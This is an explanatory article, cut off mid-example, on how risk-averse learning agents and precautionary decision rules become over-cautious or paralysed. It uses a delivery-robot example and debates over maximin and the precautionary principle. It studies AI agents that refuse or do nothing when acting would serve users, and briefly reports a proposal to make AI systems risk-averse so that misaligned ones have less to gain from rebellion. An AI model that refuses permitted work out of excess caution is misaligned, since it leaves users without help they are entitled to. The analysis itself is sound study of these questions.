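# Over-caution and paralysis in risk-averse learning agents

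## What is risk aversion in a learning agent, and when does caution become over-caution?

A risk-averse learning agent is a program that learns from experience how to act and gives bad results more weight than their probability alone would. Designers build such agents for jobs where many small successes don't make up for an occasional disaster, such as driving a car or choosing a patient's treatment. The agent is over-cautious when it gives up more value for safety than the people it serves would want on reflection. Paralysis is the extreme case, in which the agent either finds no action acceptable or always takes the null action, which is whatever counts as doing nothing, such as staying still, stopping or refusing.

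Most work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe the basic loop. The agent observes a state (where a robot is, say, and how full its battery is), takes an action, and receives a new state together with a reward, which is just a number. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each situation. The return is the total reward over one run of a task, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards arriving later:

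$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The agent doesn't start out knowing which actions lead to reward, so it has to explore by taking some actions partly to learn what they do. This makes safety difficult because, as Mahajan and Seymour note, some mistakes are bad enough to prevent any further learning.

### A robot that can stay or go

Suppose a delivery robot has a single decision to make. If it stays in the depot, its return is 0. If it goes out, it has a 0.99 probability of delivering a parcel, for a return of +10, and a 0.01 probability of crashing, for a return of −100.

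The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the expected return, the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G]$$

Here π is the policy. Going has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so a risk-neutral robot goes. A risk-averse objective replaces the average with one of several more pessimistic measures.

The oldest trick is to subtract a penalty for variance, so that an option loses value the more its results spread out:

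$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The variance of going is about 120. With λ = 0.1, the value of going drops to about −3.1, and the robot stays. But variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an option can improve in every possible outcome and still score worse, because the improvement widened the spread. If the robot is offered a free lottery ticket that pays +50 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, it values the ticket at 5 − 22.5 = −17.5 at λ = 0.1. Turning the ticket down is clearly over-cautious, since the robot could only gain by taking it.

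Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes, and a smaller α means more risk aversion. *R2L* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_G^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_G^{-1}(u)$ is the return at the u-th quantile, counting up from the worst. Set α = 0.10 and fill the worst tenth of the robot's outcomes from the bottom. Crashes take up 0.01 of it. Successful deliveries have to fill the other 0.09, since there are no other bad outcomes left. The average is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.10 = −1. Staying is worth 0, so the robot stays, and forgoes 8.9 per run on average.

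(A shortcut formula is common, in which CVaR is the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give it only for continuous outcomes, and the robot shows why. Its 10% quantile is +10, every outcome lies at or below +10, and the shortcut just returns the plain average of 8.9.)

Entropic risk weights bad returns exponentially, through a parameter β:

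$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

A larger β means more risk aversion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for small β, the result is close to the expected return minus β/2 times the variance. This approximation can be badly wrong when a rare outcome is very bad. At β = 0.05, it gives a value of about +5.9 for going, whereas the exact formula gives about −14.7.

At the far end is maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad:

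$$\max_\pi \; \min_\omega \; G^\pi(\omega)$$

Here ω ranges over every outcome with nonzero probability. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls the worst-case measure arguably the most risk-averse, since it depends only on an option's worst outcome. The robot stays, and it would stay even if the chance of a crash were one in a billion.

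All of these take the probabilities as known. In practice someone has to estimate them. Researchers write a task down as a Markov decision process: a list of states, actions and rewards, plus the probabilities P that each action leads from one state to another. In a robust Markov decision process the agent has a whole set 𝒫 of plausible models and plans against the worst of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem, in slightly different notation, as

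$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G]$$

Suppose test drives have shown only that the crash probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The robot plans as if it were 10%, so it values going at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

This matches the CVaR figure because, as Grand-Clément explains, CVaR at level α equals the worst expected return an adversary could arrange if it may multiply the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.10, the adversary can raise the probability of a crash from 1% to 10%. But in the CVaR case the robot is cautious because it dislikes odds it already knows. In the robust case it is uncertain about the odds themselves, so more test drives, by the robot or someone else, could shrink the set of models until going looks fine.

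The last common approach keeps harm in a separate account. The agent maximises expected return subject to a limit b on expected cost C:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

If a crash counts as a cost of 1, going has an expected cost of 0.01. A limit of 0.02 on expected cost lets the robot go every time. A limit of 0.005 lets it go on a random half of its runs, and a limit of 0 keeps it in the depot. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter limit, on the CVaR of the cost (the average over its highest values) instead of its expectation, so fewer policies qualify.

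### Four failures under one name

A robot that never leaves its depot could be there for at least four reasons, and from the outside they look the same.

Inaction may simply be the best policy under the objective. For the robot with CVaR at level 0.10, staying scores 0 and going scores −1, so a perfect optimiser will stay. Better training, if anything, makes the agent find the null action more reliably, so avoiding this behaviour requires changing the objective. The 2026 paper *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* describes a small grid world with a green goal and red hazard squares. It argues that a sufficiently risk-averse agent should put avoiding the red squares above reaching the goal, even though wandering near the edge for all 35 steps would usually mean a return of −35.

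An agent can also be over-cautious because training never reaches a policy that is better by the agent's own objective. McCarthy and colleagues put an agent in a maze with a short path, which carries a small chance of a very large cost, and a long path, which has a fixed cost within the limit. The long path is the correct choice under the agent's risk-averse objective, but when the danger on the short path was rare enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to conservative exploration, with the agent overestimating the cost of the long path.

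An agent can also become over-cautious because it stops gathering the evidence that would correct its estimates. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and crashes on its third trip. Its average per trip is now about −27, so it stays in the depot, where it can't learn that the true expected value is +8.9. This can happen even without a risk-averse objective. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) studies a standard learning rule that mostly picks whichever action has looked best so far and tries a random one less and less often. The rule seldom returns to an action after bad luck, so its estimate for that action stays too low. The paper proves that when one option has a certain value and the others meet some conditions, the rule ends up behaving as if it were perfectly risk-averse.

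Finally, every option may fail the agent's test for an acceptable action. If the robot's cost limit is exactly 0, and even a parked robot has a tiny chance of tripping someone in the depot, then going and staying both break the limit. The rule now offers no guidance, and the robot falls back on whatever default its programmers left in the code. (Critics say maximin has a similar problem, which its defenders dispute.) Learning can also leave an agent with no acceptable action. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) describes an algorithm that permanently flags an action once it has led to an unpleasant signal, or to a situation in which every proposed action is already flagged. Even a flag caused by a freak accident is never removed.

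Mahajan and Seymour similarly ask whether people who avoid too much are pursuing a pathological objective or applying a bad rule of thumb to a normal one. The question is also worth asking about machines before choosing a remedy, because more exploration might help the robot with the unlucky third trip but would not help the robot whose objective actually ranks the depot first.

### Whose attitude to risk?

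We can't tell from this whether the robot in the depot is over-cautious, because caution is excessive only relative to a standard, and someone has to supply that standard. If a crash would kill a pedestrian and end the company, staying in the depot may be right, and −100 was the wrong number to use.

The natural standard for judging an agent's caution is its user's attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI agent as misaligned if it is too risky or too cautious when acting on a user's behalf. But most users are not risk-neutral. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence, including a well-known set of lottery experiments in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. So an agent isn't over-cautious just because it falls short of the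 highest expected return, since most people would too.

It is also not obvious that the agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues lay out three positions. On the deferential view, the agent adopts its user's attitude. On the permissive view, it may adopt any reasonable attitude, including one its developers chose. On the "required" view, some outside standard fixes the right attitude, whatever the user or the developers prefer. Deference seems most plausible for an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name. It is much less plausible for a self-driving car whose owner likes to cut across lanes, and people may reasonably judge some tools by their results.

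Whether caution is excessive also depends on how many decisions are considered together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But to a designer setting the policy for all such choices, the safe option looks unreasonable. Over a hundred independent cases, it saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

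The same arithmetic applies to the robot. Over a hundred independent trips, going brings in 890 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is below one in ten million. If CVaR at level 0.10 is applied to the total for all hundred trips, rather than to each trip, going is worth about +668, so the robot goes even though its level of risk aversion hasn't changed. Splitting a task more finely can have the opposite effect. Rigter gives a two-step example in which CVaR at level 0.5 puts the cost at 3 when applied to the whole run, but at 4 when reapplied at every step, because the stepwise version assumes bad luck each time.

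The argument against trip-by-trip caution is strong, but only where losses can be added up and absorbed. If each trip carries a 1% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in a hundred trips is about 63%. The fleet should still drive if a crash only dents a bumper, but if a crash is ruinous, every extra trip adds to the risk of ruin, and there may be no later deliveries to make up for the loss.

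Designers can also want more caution than users do. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues for making AI systems risk-averse, so that a system that turned out to have bad goals would accept a small, certain payment (possibly around ten cents a day) for cooperating. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which tries to instil the trait through training, explains that such a system gets steeply less value from each extra unit of resources, so it has less to gain from rebellion. If the trait also made the system's investment advice timid, a user could fairly complain of over-caution even though the system was behaving as its designer wanted.

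The value of 0 for staying is also a judgement. It suits a parcel of garden furniture, which can wait. If the parcel holds insulin, leaving it in the depot might warrant a −5, and a robot using CVaR at level 0.10 would then go out, because going scores −1.

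## Does the maximin rule forbid every action?

Of the objectives that keep the robot in its depot, maximin draws the harshest criticism. Critics say that since any action could end badly, anyone who took the rule seriously could never do anything. The statistician Abraham Wald brought maximin into decision theory in the 1940s as a rule for choosing without probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't put a probability on each one.

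Maximin has also become a common way to formalise the precautionary principle from environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Maximin always approves at least one action, because in any finite list of options, at least one has a worst outcome no worse than those of the others. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) defines a decision rule as taking a set of options and returning those that no other option beats. If every option loses to some other, the rule returns the empty set, which is paralysis in the strict sense. Maximin never returns the empty set, but some rules that people confuse with it do.

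### A veto, a missed job and a tie

The paralysis objection comes from Sunstein (2002), whose *The Paralyzing Principle* criticizes a rule that works as a veto. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation poses such risks too. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water might have saved from six to more than a hundred lives a year. It might also have pushed people onto private wells with worse contamination, and its cost of over $200 million a year could have taken perhaps 30 lives by making people poorer. Sunstein argues that if a regulator applies the veto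 evenly, it rules out every step, "including no step at all".

The veto, like the robot's cost limit of 0, tests each option against a fixed standard, so it can reject all of them. Maximin compares the options with each other, so it still selects one, though the choice may be bad. A regulator using it would compare the worst case for nuclear power with the worst case for coal and choose the option whose worst case was less terrible.

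The economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin often gives bad answers. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. The New York job is tedious and badly paid. The Chicago job is interesting and well paid, but taking it means catching a plane, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. Death is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi calls such decisions absurd. They are over-cautious by most people's standards, but they aren't paralysis, because the rule still permits one of the options.

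The example also depends on leaving out the ways to die in New York. If it included the chance of being run over on the way to the dull job, both jobs would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would approve both without giving a reason to prefer either. This indifference is a separate problem from timidity, but maximin can produce either one, depending on which accidents the example includes.

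### When every option shares the same disaster

Suppose an agent can do A, do B or do nothing, and the world is in either an ordinary state or a catastrophic one.

| Option | Ordinary state | Catastrophic state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1000 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1000 | 95 |
| Nothing | 0 | −1000 | 100 |

Maximin depends only on the catastrophic column, so it ranks all three actions equally. This is a poor result because A is never worse than the others and yields a far higher reward if the world is ordinary. A person would choose A, but a program needs a rule for breaking the tie. If it takes the first action on its list and that is the null action, it will do nothing every time. This looks like paralysis, but a better tie-breaking rule would fix it.

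The natural candidate is leximin, which compares worst outcomes first, then the next-worst if those tie, and so on. Gray's lecture slides, *Harsanyi and Rawls*, present it as the rule that the philosopher John Rawls favoured. Here the next-worst outcomes are 100, 5 and 0, so leximin picks A. But if A's worst outcome were −1001 instead of −1000, leximin would rank A last, regardless of its next-worst outcome. One extra point of loss in a state that is already a disaster would outweigh a gain of 95 or more in the ordinary state. Leximin therefore helps only when the worst outcomes tie exactly, which is rare.

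Minimax regret is less sensitive to the change. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. When A's worst outcome is −1001, its largest regret is 1, compared with 95 for B and 100 for doing nothing. The rule keeps picking A until A's worst outcome falls below −1095.

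The two approaches also differ on remedies that might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would help. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5.

| Option | Only the chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
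|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, where the worst outcome is −12, over adding the chemical, where it is −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, whose largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Hansson defends the maximin answer as the precautionary one, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst outcome. But maximin also ranks doing nothing above any remedy that has a downside and might fail, because the remedy's worst case is the disaster plus the downside. By this logic, a patient with a fatal disease should refuse any treatment that has side effects and isn't certain to work.

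Minimax regret has its own defect, because an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fertiliser for the lake that scores +4 if the lake is recovering anyway and −20 otherwise. Its largest regret is 15, so minimax regret rules it out. But it raises the best available payoff in the middle column from 0 to 4, which raises the regret of adding iron acetate there from 5 to 9, and minimax regret now favours doing nothing. Decision theorists usually want an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes this as perhaps the most central requirement of its kind. Minimax regret violates it, because doing nothing stops being acceptable when the fertiliser is withdrawn.

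### Letting in the best case, or some probabilities

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a mix of its worst and best outcomes:

$$h \times \text{worst} + (1-h) \times \text{best}$$

The weight h runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism, with h = 1 giving maximin. If A's worst outcome is −1001, A still scores higher for any h below about 0.99, so only an almost completely pessimistic agent would reject A over the extra point of loss. But the score depends only on the best and worst outcomes, so an option that yields 100 in nine states and −1000 in a tenth scores the same as one that yields 100 in a single state and −1000 in the other nine.

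Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, uses what the agent knows about probabilities. It applies the worst-case planning of a robust Markov decision process to a single choice, valuing each option under whichever probabilities in a plausible set are worst for it. Suppose the catastrophic state, like the robot's crash, has a probability between 0.1% and 10%. At 10%, A is worth about −10, even with its worst outcome at −1001, while B is worth −95.5 and doing nothing is worth −100, so A ranks first. If the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, the set has to include a 100% chance of catastrophe, so the rule becomes maximin again and A ranks last.

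Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, combines the two ideas into a tool for regulators, who would take a weighted average of the best and worst plausible models. If one model puts the expected harm of a decision at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, a regulator who puts 70% of the weight on the worse model would treat the harm as $7.3 billion (leaving aside any adjustment for risk aversion). Farber likes the approach partly because politicians and the public can understand what the choice of weight means. That is an advantage over burying the choice in technical analysis, but politicians and the public still have to decide how pessimistic to be and which models are plausible enough to count.

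### Saving maximin for special cases

Another response is to restrict where people use maximin. Rawls relied on the rule in his theory of justice but never recommended it for choices in general. As Sunstein reports, he thought it suited a chooser who has little or no idea of the probabilities, who cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and whose other options have outcomes one could hardly accept. The rule is most plausible when all three conditions hold. Harsanyi's traveller fails the first two, because crash rates are well known and the better job matters a great deal.

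The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions for using maximin, and added that the threats must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would surely take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner thinks climate change also fits the conditions, because the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable compared with the damage that might otherwise result.

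The condition about gains is the weak point. If maximin costs almost nothing to follow, the advice is close to trivial, as Sunstein notes, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. If it costs a lot, the condition fails and Rawls's argument no longer applies. Sunstein thinks the condition fails for climate change, since governments that did everything possible to eliminate the worst case would raise energy prices and push people into poverty. He and Gardiner seem to be discussing different policies, because stabilising emissions is much cheaper than eliminating the worst case.

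Sunstein defends maximin in limited cases. Many economists object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it, but he replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. Giving up great wealth to avoid a disaster looks crazy if its odds are known to be one in a million, but under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows the odds. He accepts that such uncertainty is "pretty rare" but says it does occur.

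Even then, a regulator can often judge how much worse one worst case is than another, and what they would have to give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the first option looks right. If that difference hardly matters but the extra 5 points do, the second looks better. On Sunstein's view, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and playing safe doesn't mean giving up a great deal.

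Sunstein also gives a good reason not to use maximin more widely. A society may face many hazards with unknown odds of catastrophe, plus many others that are merely very bad but up to 90% likely. Under maximin, the society should pay to remove every potentially catastrophic hazard, but removing even one might leave it with nothing to spend on the very bad things that will almost certainly happen. Still, he is willing to risk some over-caution where the catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be unwise: "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it."

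### Which disasters count?

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is important because, if anything imaginable counts as possible, almost every option could end in catastrophe, and maximin again ranks those options equally. Hansson (1997) concludes in *The Limits of Precaution* that people who use maximin have to exclude remote scenarios, and that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which ones.

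Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes that the evidence for a threat must first meet a minimum standard. For threats that meet it, worse outcomes justify precaution on weaker evidence. The fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health doesn't meet the standard, so the severity of the imagined damage is irrelevant. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet does meet it, because climate science gives real, if imprecise, grounds for concern.

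This order prevents anyone from winning the argument just by inventing a bigger catastrophe. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague and contested, but points out that there are clear cases on either side. That answer is reasonable for 5G and ice sheets, but threats close to the boundary remain difficult.

Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, uses the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its test run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. CERN and the courts dismissed the danger, no doubt rightly. Suppose they had instead used a rule that ignores a catastrophe if its probability is below an exact threshold and gives avoiding it absolute priority if its probability is above that threshold. A warning from one more professor might have raised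 their estimate from just below the threshold to just above it. They would then have had to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits, because of a change in the estimate too small to matter for any other purpose.

### Precautions that are worse than the danger

The philosopher Daniel Steel puts conditions on the precaution as well as on the threat. In Hopster's summary, Steel wants precautions to be proportionate, meaning consistent (they must not be worse than the harm they are meant to prevent) and efficient (they should have as few side effects as possible). Steel adds a more general rule that scientific uncertainty must not lead to paralysis when there is a threat of serious harm.

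The consistency test resolves much of Sunstein's original complaint. If a ban on nuclear power would create a worse danger from coal, the ban fails the test, and the regulator has no precautionary case for it. The risks of the precaution get the same scrutiny as the risks of the activity, which fits Hansson's conclusion that precaution has to be symmetrical.

But if nuclear power and coal both carry a credible risk of catastrophe, and neither is clearly worse, Steel's conditions require the regulator to decide without determining what to decide. The regulator needs some way to weigh a chance of catastrophe against other things, and such trade-offs are surprisingly hard to fit into a precautionary rule.

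### Can a precautionary rule be coherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle can't be a coherent decision rule at all. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems, which proves that four conditions cannot all hold:

- Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other. (This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.)
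- Trade-offs: some increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be exactly balanced by making a better non-fatal outcome more likely relative to a worse one.
- Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another in every possible state, don't prefer the other.
- Ordering: preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, so that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

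"Fatal" here simply means bad enough to cross some threshold. Peterson finds the other three conditions reasonable, so he rejects precaution.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects two of the premises. The first is the trade-off condition. Believers in precaution put fatal outcomes in a class of their own because ordinary benefits can't make up for them, so they never accepted that condition. Combining it with precaution unsurprisingly leads to a contradiction.

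He also rejects Peterson's statement of precaution, because it compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a repair crew at a leaking nuclear plant can take action X or action Y. As a rough illustration, suppose Y kills the crew in one scenario with a probability of 20%, and X kills them in five scenarios with a probability of 8% each. X is twice as likely to kill the crew overall (40%), but Peterson's condition favours it because 8% is lower than 20%.

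A further objection is that the theorem applies only when the chooser can list every possible outcome, whereas some defenders of precaution think it matters most where surprises are likely. When chlorofluorocarbons came into use, for example, nobody had listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

Stefánsson replies to the repair crew example that scenarios leading to the same outcomes should count as one. The comparison is then between 20% and 40%, and precaution correctly favours Y. He concedes that Peterson's condition can go wrong when an option has several different fatal outcomes, and restricts it to cases with only one. He argues that if a principle gives bad results even in those simple cases, this also counts against the general principle.

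Stefánsson then proves a stronger result than Peterson's. It doesn't assume dominance, and it requires only that the benefits at least make up for the extra risk, rather than balance it exactly. This weaker condition avoids Steel's objection that exact balancing makes no sense when we have only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence". It is also hard to reject without becoming an absolutist. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support even if they have heard warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as safer roads and more accurate diagnoses.

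The proof adds up small steps. Suppose that a rise of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe is "sufficient" to trigger precaution, and a rise of a tenth of a point isn't. (These figures are illustrative, and the theorem needs no exact probabilities.) Policy 0 has a 2% chance of catastrophe. Policy 1 has a 2.1% chance, along with benefits that make up for the difference, policy 2 has a 2.2% chance and further benefits, and so on. Each policy is at least as good as the one before it, so by transitivity policy 10 is at least as good as policy 0. But policy 10 has a 3% chance of catastrophe, a full point more than policy 0, so precaution requires ranking policy 0 strictly above policy 10, which is a contradiction.

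If each step is a clear improvement, policy 10 beats policy 9, which beats policy 8, and so on down to policy 0, which beats policy 10. Every policy loses to some other policy, so a rule that returns only unbeaten options returns the empty set. A precautionary rule can therefore forbid every action, even when none of the policies is especially dangerous, just because the comparisons form a cycle.

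A precautionary rule could instead set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, so that any option above the ceiling loses to any option below it. This version is compatible with transitivity. But Stefánsson shows that, if it allows some trade-offs below the ceiling, it conflicts with the principle that when one package is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't interact, it is at least as good overall. Suppose the ceiling is 1% and four farm chemicals each have an independent 0.3% chance of causing the same disaster. A regulator could approve each chemical separately and still have to reject the four together, because their combined chance is about 1.2%. To be sure of staying below the ceiling, the regulator would have to assess together every chemical that anyone will ever propose.

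That is awkward but much less damaging than a contradiction. Stefánsson allows that defenders of precaution might accept it, and a regulator could ease the problem by setting a budget for total risk and counting each new chemical's risk against it. A ceiling also doesn't help the regulator choose between two options that both exceed it, and if the regulator treats it as a veto, it rules out both.

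Peterson's first theorem is easier to avoid. Stewart proves a more general version, which doesn't assume that every pair of options can be ranked, to answer critics who think catastrophes and ordinary goods can't be compared. In this version, two options that are equally likely to lead to catastrophe must both be acceptable. But swapping two of an option's harmless outcomes, so that the better one becomes more likely, improves the option without changing its chance of catastrophe. Both versions should then be acceptable, yet clearly only the improved one is. This is the same kind of tie as in the table of A, B and nothing, and a cautious chooser can break it by comparing ordinary benefits. Stewart concedes that a defender of precaution might do this.

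### Giving up trade-offs

The most direct way to escape Stefánsson's results is to refuse all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, defend such a rule. The chooser first minimises the probability of catastrophe, and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. The rule doesn't produce cyclic preferences, and it always selects an option. But it is as oversensitive as leximin, since the slightest reduction in the chance of catastrophe outranks any benefit.

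The threshold for catastrophe also causes trouble. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. It defines catastrophe as some number x of patients needing intensive care. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown the number would be at most x − 1, so a large enough economic gain would justify staying open. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts x, one patient more than the others' maximum. There is now a tiny chance of catastrophe, so no economic gain of any size can justify staying open.

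The government could avoid this jump by leaving the threshold vague. But then, for some pairs of policies, it will be indeterminate which one the government should choose. If the rule permits either of them, a series of reasonable-looking steps can lead the government back to the policy it started with. If it permits neither, and no other policies are available, the government is paralysed.

Stefánsson counts both paralysis and inconsistency against the rule, but paralysis is worse for an agent that has to act. The agent is paralyzed only if its designer forbids both options whenever it can't rank them. The designer could instead let it pick either one, which would sometimes make it inconsistent but would still let it act.

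Stewart notes that some decision theorists avoid an empty set by assuming that the agent can always abstain or keep to the status quo. This assumption guarantees the agent an option, but it exempts that option from the test that all the others had to pass. For the dying lake, the exempt option is to do nothing, and the lake then dies in two of the three scenarios.

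## When is doing nothing the best policy under a risk-averse objective?

If an agent scores the null action like any other option, knows every probability and optimises perfectly, then neither bad training nor missing evidence can explain why it does nothing. The cause is the objective. For simple tasks, we can calculate exactly how much risk aversion makes doing nothing the best policy.

### Where the robot stops

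The delivery robot gets 0 for staying in its depot and +10 for a delivery, or −100 on the 1% of trips that end in a crash. For any CVaR level α of 0.01 or more, the same calculation as before values going at

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-100) + (\alpha - 0.01) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{1.1}{\alpha}$$

This is negative when α is below 0.11. With a variance penalty, going is worth 8.9 − 119.79λ, which is negative when λ exceeds about 0.074. Under entropic risk, going has a negative value when

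$$0.99\,e^{-10\beta} + 0.01\,e^{100\beta} > 1$$

which happens when β exceeds about 0.034. (The small-β approximation would put the threshold at about 0.15.)

Now suppose engineers make crashes ten times rarer.

| Objective | The robot stays when | Crash probability 1% | Crash probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α is below | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Variance penalty | λ is above | 0.074 | 0.82 |
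| Entropic risk | β is above | 0.034 | 0.061 |

The CVaR threshold falls in proportion, because crashes now take up a tenth as much of the tail. The entropic threshold less than doubles. Its formula multiplies the probability of a crash by $e^{100\beta}$, so a small rise in β cancels a large gain in safety. At β = 0.07, the robot stays in the depot even with the new brakes.

β also depends on the units. If someone converts the rewards from dollars to cents, every return becomes a hundred times larger and the threshold drops from 0.034 to 0.00034. A robot with β = 0.01 that used to make deliveries would now stay put, though nothing about the task has changed. CVaR doesn't have this problem.

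In longer tasks, too, the best policy under entropic risk changes only at particular values of β, as Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. In a randomly generated task, each change almost surely affects the action in only one state at one time step. So as β rises, an agent with many decisions to make will usually give up its risky actions one at a time rather than all at once.

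A gambling experiment shows the same gradual retreat. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, used a relative of entropic risk called entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which takes a level α like CVaR's and chooses β for itself:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right] + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\beta}\right\}$$

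EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so it is a slightly more pessimistic version of the same measure. The gambler starts with a random amount of capital, up to a cap of 7, and can bet any part of it or quit. Each bet wins with probability 0.68, so every unit staked gains 0.36 on average. The reward is the final capital, or −1 if the gambler goes broke.

At α = 0.9, the best policy makes large bets. At α = 0.4, it bets one unit at a time and quits if it gets down to its last unit. At α = 0.2, it always quits immediately, despite the favourable odds.

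In 7,000 simulated games, the quitting policy ended with anything from 1 to 7 units, while the α = 0.4 policy, which makes small bets, always ended with either 1 or 7. Quitting averaged 4 units and betting about 5.4. The worst outcome is 1 unit under both policies, but betting raises its chance from about 14% to 26%, so every game in the worst fifth ends with 1. Quitting is therefore the best policy under the designer's objective. Whether it is over-cautious depends on how badly the gambler needs more than one unit.

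### Caution that compounds

So far, each agent has applied its risk measure once, to the return from the whole run. Many algorithms instead apply it at every step, and the extra caution this adds can grow with the number of steps.

Suppose a robot can set out on a ten-step journey, with no turning back, to collect a prize of 5. At each step it loses 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. On average it loses 1 in total, so its expected return is 4.

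If the robot applies CVaR at level 0.1 to the whole journey, it averages over the worst 10% of journeys. The chance of three or more losses is about 7%, so those journeys all fall in this tail, and journeys with two losses fill the remaining 3%. The tail averages about 2.85 losses, which makes the journey worth about +2.15, so the robot goes.

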